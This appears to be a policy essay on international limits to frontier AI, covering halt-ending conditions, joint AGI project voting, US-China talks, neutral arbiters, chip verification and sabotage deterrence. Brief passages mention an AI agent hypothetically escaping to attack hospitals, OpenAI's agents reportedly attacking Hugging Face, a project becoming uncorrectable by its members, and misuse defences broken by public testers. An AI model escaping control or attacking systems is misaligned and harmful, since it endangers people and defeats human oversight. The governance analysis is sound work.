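Designers of a halt have thought much less about how to end it. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments will want to know how a halt would end before they sign. He reviewed a group of arms-control and environmental treaties, including those on ballistic missiles and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how one country may leave.

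Finke assumes a limit on computing power and looks for a "relaxation condition", a test that raises the limit once someone has met it. A good condition should track the real danger even when people try to manipulate it. It should also leave countries some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. He puts these aims roughly in that order of importance and rates seven options:

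| What would end or loosen the limits | Tracks the danger | Leaves countries free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country leaves after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
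| Enough progress in preparing for AI's dangers | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Ending a halt on a fixed date is simple, but companies could spend the halt preparing to race again the day it ended, and could lobby against renewal. Making the end depend on incidents could reward sabotage, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. The incident record would also be weak evidence about the danger of stronger models, because only models the treaty allowed would be in use.

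Progress in preparing for the dangers is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an AI system with new defences against misuse. Testers attacked it for 3,000 hours in total, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments that had accepted the first result as proof would have lifted the limits too early.

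A panel of experts could judge the evidence instead, but governments might disagree with the panel about how much weight to give, for example, unemployment compared with a small chance of human extinction. That choice is political as well as technical, and Hastings-Woodhouse had the same difficulty in limiting her board to safety.

Finke recommends a halt of five years. During that time the countries would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and they would have to agree to its proposals. If they could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave early with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started one.

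The draft by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely. They suggest lifting the restrictions once several things are true:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- There is a global AI project that proceeds cautiously under international monitoring.

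These conditions appear in their explanation and not in the treaty's rules, so the council would make the final decision. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

When the parties disagree about whether it is safe to resume development, the MIRI draft lets the more cautious country prolong the halt, while Finke's plan lets the less cautious one end it. If the United States thinks it is safe to resume after five years and China does not, China can veto a higher limit under the MIRI draft, so the halt continues. Under Finke's plan, the halt has to be renewed by agreement, so the United States can end it by refusing.

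Finke's plan would be easier to sign, because no government would risk being stuck in a halt it no longer believed in. It would also protect people less, since a government that wanted to race would only have to wait. As a compromise, the halt could continue by default unless a large majority of a wider council voted to end it, so that one country could not prolong it for commercial or strategic reasons.

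### When a project outgrows its members

Scher and colleagues list a joint project among the conditions for ending the halt, but Finke warns that it could become powerful relative to any single country that created it. Few governments would want that, so they might never build it, and the halt would continue. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also prolong the halt by staying out.

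Members could at first control the project through its budget, buildings and electricity supply. These controls would weaken once the project earned its own money and its AI gave better military and economic advice than any government had. A country could still seize a computing centre on its own territory, as the designers of the 1946 atomic authority expected governments to do with atomic plants. But the seizure might give that country the project's most powerful model.

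The risk that members lose control of a joint AGI project depends on the technology. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes several scenarios that could follow the creation of AGI. In the mildest, progress is slow, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much disruption. A joint project would then be one large laboratory among several. If progress were fast and the project had a monopoly, which a proposal like MAGIC would create on purpose, its members might lose the ability to correct it.

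### Giving each country a share

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, tries to keep the benefits of a monopoly while limiting this danger. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He says he is not confident in all the details.

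MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business and not for war or science. In MacAskill's version, a small group of democracies would found the project and ban other frontier training. Each country's votes would match its share of ownership, and the United States would have 52%.

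The power such a share gives a member depends on the voting rule. If a decision needs a fraction q of the votes, a member with a fraction s can pass it alone when s is at least q, and can block it alone when s is greater than 1 − q. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, any member with more than a third of the votes can block a decision alone.

In an illustrative project, country A has 40% of the votes, B has 25%, C has 20% and D has 15%. Every important decision needs two-thirds of the votes. B, C and D together have 60%, so they cannot pass such a decision without A. But A needs at least two of them, since even A and B together have only 65%.

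| What needs two-thirds | A votes yes, the others no | A votes no, the others yes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The run does not start | The run does not start |
| Stopping a training run | The run continues | The run continues |

Under a two-thirds rule, a member with more than a third of the votes can prevent any run by itself if the project needs permission to start. If the members have to vote to stop a run, the same member can keep it going while everyone else objects. A country joining such a project should therefore care as much about what happens without a decision as about its number of votes. For safety, the better rule is to require a large majority to start or resume a run and only a small minority to stop one.

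Intelsat's voting rules were a version of this. At first, the American member, Comsat, had about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's share. The western European members, with about 30%, could therefore block these decisions by voting together. Later rules capped any member's vote at 40%.

With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every decision that took a simple majority. Its partners could block only decisions that required a larger share. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would need allies with almost another 15%. It probably wouldn't join without a majority, but that majority is in tension with MacAskill's aim of restraining the leading country, since an American president trying to take power would start with most of the votes.

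MacAskill proposes spreading control of the chips and the weights among the members as well. A government can ignore a vote, but a country that holds a necessary part of the system can refuse to let it run. Belfield describes one way to do this, using chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Engineers would still have to build chips that the host country could not tamper with. Any member could also stop the project for selfish reasons by withholding its key.

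*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that would share ownership without creating an international project. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal governance and better protection against government seizure, and countries could add international agreements where useful. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo and says he is not highly confident in it. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, his main argument is that people have long experience with property rights and none with new institutions for AI.

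Critics say that shareholders want profits and could not stop a company that used AGI to seize power. Bostrom replies that under his proposal the government would regulate companies or enter into a partnership with them. That answers the objection for citizens of the company's home country, if their government is willing to act, but it does less for everyone else. An Indian pension fund with shares in an American developer would get its part of the profits, but India would still depend on the US government to stop a dangerous model.

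## Who could act as a neutral third party between the United States and China

Plans for a treaty or a joint AI project assume that the United States and China could agree on who checks them. Their presidents met twice in the autumn of 2026 and set up regular talks on AI, but neither government publicly offered to let an outsider test its models or stop its developers.

### What the two governments have said

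On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

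Eleven days later, with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, Trump said that "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, would be a big topic. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also."

China's official position sounds quite different. When the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China has also founded an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to create in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement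 on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders.

The new organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua does not mention any power to test or stop a model. Washington would not accept the organisation as neutral anyway, since China, its main rival, founded and hosts it. So Trump was partly right about China's position. Unlike him, Beijing wants shared rules, but it has not proposed letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories either.

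The talks between the two governments have been more practical than the speeches. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed on 20 September that each country alert the other to AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calls it an AI dialogue. In both texts, the governments promise further talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents.

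In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

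BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) went further, reporting that the presidents had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This is probably an exaggeration, because the Chinese account doesn't mention such an agreement and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump warning at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

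An incident channel is useful even without guardrails. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word, because the country that reports an incident also decides what to disclose.

### Why neither accepts an outside enforcer

Chatham House, a London think tank, explained the deadlock before the autumn summits. It said that the United States has no reason to restrain its AI companies through a treaty because it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Each government hopes superintelligence would give it an advantage its rival could not match, and fears what would happen if its rival developed it first.

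The explanation for the American position is incomplete. A government signs an arms treaty mainly to restrain the other side, which its own laws can't do. Congress can regulate Anthropic but not DeepSeek. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so the United States has something to gain from a treaty, but he apparently expects it to gain more by staying ahead.

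An arbiter would also have to overcome objections over secrecy from the United States as much as from China. The US government classifies its own benchmark for hacking ability, and it would almost certainly not let a Chinese inspector examine the weights of a model that the NSA uses.

Chatham House also doubts existing institutions. The UN cannot override a sovereign government, and because it works by consensus, its texts tend towards what the least willing member will accept. Regulators also have much less money than the industry. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Chatham House expects that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

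### Testing the candidates

Each candidate needs access, competence, no stake in the outcome, the trust of both governments and the power to act.

**The UN Security Council** has the most formal power, since it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. It discussed AI on 23 September 2026. The planned speakers were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Bengio called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Altman and Amodei asked governments to step in because self-regulation was no longer enough (Swartz, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, 2026).

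The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Two American companies had asked for more international regulation than their government would accept. The UN Security Council employs no one who can test a model. The United States and China can also each veto any action against themselves, as the five nuclear powers can when the nuclear inspectorate refers a case to the Council.

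**The UN's scientific panel** is less powerful and closer to neutral. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two from any one country. Bengio is its vice-chair. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits but does not recommend policies, and its remit excludes military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the list of members and the United States voted against it. The panel has no right to examine unreleased models, so it depends on what developers and researchers publish. It could still help settle a factual dispute, such as how reliable a test for deception is. The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting with no authority, where governments and others can discuss such findings.

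**The network of national AI institutes** has much more technical skill. Its members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 and includes the American, British, Japanese, Singaporean and Kenyan governments and the European Union, but not China.

The institutes also have a stake in the results, because they belong to governments. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. The measurement may well be right, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials could not be expected to regard his department as neutral. China would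 also have reason to worry about who else would see a model it submitted to Britain's institute, because British spies said they had got Anthropic's Mythos model through it.

**Britain's planned G20 compact** on AI would at least include both rivals, since the United States and China both belong to this group of large economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has no permanent staff, no inspectors and no way to punish a member, and every member must agree to its declarations. A compact could commit members to common definitions or to telling each other about serious incidents, but someone else would have to check that they complied.

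**A group of middle powers** could offer more, since a few of them make equipment or memory that advanced chips require and could threaten to withhold it from a country that refused inspection. The main difficulty is that they need both the United States and China. Chatham House finds that worry about losing access to frontier technology has made such countries less keen on strict rules. Several have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply of chips and other technology, so China would see the group as part of the American side.

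Rivals have tried to solve that difficulty by each choosing some of the neutral parties. The Korean armistice of 1953 set up a commission to check that neither side was bringing in extra weapons. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four members often split two against two, and the commission had no way to reach a finding when they did. Each side accused the other of cheating, and in 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from the South.

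**Private evaluators** such as METR have the skill to test AI models, and they have no army. Doubts about who pays them apply here too, and nearly all the leading ones are American or British. Many of the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators can test those models without permission, but they need the developer's help to test a closed American model thoroughly. In both countries, they need an invitation to test unreleased models, which matter most.

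| Candidate | Access | Competence | No stake | Trust of both sides | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | None of its own | Low | No | Limited | High, but either rival can veto |
| UN scientific panel | Published evidence | High, but no laboratory | Mostly | More from China | None |
| National institutes | To some models, by agreement | High | No | Little from China | Varies at home, none abroad |
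| British G20 compact | None yet | Could borrow Britain's | No | Both are members | Persuasion |
| Middle powers | None yet | Mixed | Partly | Depends on the countries | Some, through chip supply |
| Private evaluators | When developers agree | High | Partly | Little from China | None |

The candidates that could force a great power to do something are the ones with the largest stakes or the ones that the great powers control. Combining candidates would help a little. For instance, the scientific panel could choose a test, and American and Chinese testers could run it side by side. But no candidate in the table could make either government submit its best model.

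### Checking the chips instead

A government has less need of an impartial arbiter if it can establish the facts in a way that neither side can fake. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a method for doing this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, and his question was how to catch someone who secretly trained a model larger than the rules allowed. In outline, the scheme works like this:

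1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, so that each knows how many the other has and where they are.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if the weights change at all, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights.
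4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them and read the fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the training run it came from. Part of that run is then repeated on computers that both sides have inspected. If the repeat gives the same fingerprint, the record is genuine.

The shared computers would have no outside connection and would report only whether the record matched and whether the run followed the rules. They could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities and report only a score, so inspectors would not obtain any working attacks.

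Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips took part in a secret run and inspectors examined n at random, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a country with a million chips used 10,000 of them, or 1%, to cheat, examining 300 would catch it about 95% of the time. If it used only 1,000, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance of catching it, but the secret run would also take ten times as long.

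The formula covers only chips on the register, so it would not count those in a hidden data centre. It therefore depends on a complete register, which is getting harder to compile. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as China tried to build its own supply. An American inspector would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centres.

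Some of the parts already exist. Fingerprints of this kind are routine in computing. Nvidia's recent AI chips can prove they are running approved software, and the company has built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to arrive. Satellites can spot large data centres.

Most of the rest has not been built. No chipmaker sells a chip that keeps the log in step 2, and nobody has shown that such a log would be safe from a government with unlimited time to take the chip apart. There is also no shared test centre. Repeating a run exactly is difficult because rounding varies slightly with the order in which chips do the arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, intended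 to catch cheating even if one layer fails. It concludes that states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still need to be built and tested.

Training methods have also changed since Shavit wrote. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate a model's attempts at a task, which looks a lot like ordinary use of the model. A rule about training would therefore have to cover some computing that is not declared as training.

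Verification also doesn't remove the need to trust whoever makes the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in a chip the company sold there. Nvidia denied there were any. China would be even more suspicious of a chip deliberately built with monitoring software. Monitoring devices attached to the outside of the chips would be easier to accept, because engineers from both countries could design them together and take random samples apart.

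Even perfect equipment could show only that a run exceeded a limit. Someone would still have to set the limit and force a government that failed the inspection to switch its systems off.

### Threatening to sabotage the other side's project

Fear of sabotage could restrain the United States and China without a neutral enforcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce AI capable of dominating other countries. Because each side knows this, both should be deterred from seeking dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

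The sabotage could begin with spying, after which hackers or employees working for the rival could corrupt a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, and missile strikes would come last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought MAIM already roughly described the situation between the great powers, but that those powers should make it more stable. Governments could agree on which responses to expect, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually let each other inspect them. The strategy's other two parts are keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive in chips and weapons.

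MAIM lets each government halt its rival's project and decide for itself whether that project has gone too far. The government that is falling behind has the most at stake in that decision.

A simple model shows when the threat of sabotage is believable. Let p be the chance that the project would otherwise give its owner dominance, L what the rival would then lose, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and C what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than C. With illustrative values of 100 for L, 10 for C and one-half for s, the rival attacks once p passes 20%. If the owner spreads the project's weights and chips over so many sites that s falls to one-tenth, the rival never gains by attacking, even if it is certain that the project will succeed. A determined government could therefore escape the threat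 by hiding and dispersing its data centres.

Soon after the strategy came out, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised its comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), they doubted that the threat would be as reliable or stabilising. One obvious difference is that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it can afford to wait until it is sure, whereas a country that fears superintelligence has to act on incomplete evidence, before the system works.

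Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, focused on that evidence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can count data centres, but satellites wouldn't see a better algorithm, which could take a project much further. A government might therefore miss a breakthrough and act too late, or imagine one and attack for nothing.

There is also no clear line to enforce. AI already does a substantial share of the research at leading American developers. The developers describe this as ordinary progress, but a nervous Chinese official could already call it a bid for dominance. Enforcing a line by attacking a data centre in Texas would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

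A defender of MAIM can fairly reply that deterrence does not need certainty, since even a modest risk of losing a $100 billion data centre might make a government more cautious. MAIM also requires no treaty or trust. This argument seems right for an open attempt to seize control of the world, but it is much less convincing for the gradual competition now under way, where each month's model is only slightly better than the last. Sabotage can also leave inspectors knowing less than before, as in Iran.

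A later proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, adds an international body that controls computing power. It could cut off a project's chips, which is far less dangerous than bombing them, and the rival would not make the decision alone. But governments would first have to put their data centres under the body's control, which carries the same risk of seizure as the 1946 plan for atomic plants. The United States and China would also have to agree on who ran it, which again requires a neutral third party.

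### Rivals that inspect each other

The United States and the Soviet Union made their most intrusive arms agreements without a neutral party. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors monitored the other side.

The hardest part was making sure nobody built new ones. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was still legal. The two missiles had similar rocket stages, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked what came out of its gates. They measured the containers and could X-ray part of a missile, which was enough to tell one type from the other without revealing the whole design. Soviet inspectors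 lived beside a factory in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. The two governments took disputes to a joint commission that had no other members.

This worked for three reasons. Missiles are large and easy to count. The ban was total, so even a single SS-20 was a violation, whatever its purpose. And each government had a reason not to obstruct the other's inspectors, because its own could expect the same treatment.

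The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. No outsider had the authority to examine the missile and decide whether it broke the treaty, and the two sides argued until the United States withdrew in 2019.

Much of this would also apply to chips. American and Chinese inspectors could live beside each other's largest data centres and chip factories, and the Utah factory is a precedent for inspecting private property. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require countries to declare every large group of chips, so any undeclared group would be a violation, which is also the most useful feature of the missile treaty.

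The approach used for missiles carries over badly to the AI models themselves. Inspectors had a machine that could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 without revealing the design. The AI equivalent would be a shared test centre, which nobody has built. The United States could accept imperfect missile inspections because ten hidden SS-20s would have barely changed the balance of power in Europe, but one hidden training run might be enough to change the balance between the United States and China. There would also be little time to settle disputes, because the American lead in AI may be only about three months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took three years to destroy their missiles.

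Direct checking therefore suits a limited agreement better than a permanent halt. The two governments could agree to report large training runs, or to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and accept that they would sometimes miss a violation. A ban on superintelligence would need much better inspections, because a single undetected violation could leave no chance to correct it.

The United States and China could also start before signing anything, by following a Cold War example. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, so that both could check their instruments. The treaties that relied on those instruments came into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test with an old AI model whose weights are already public. They could build a small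 test centre together, inspect every part of it and try to cheat each other, at no risk to either country's secrets.
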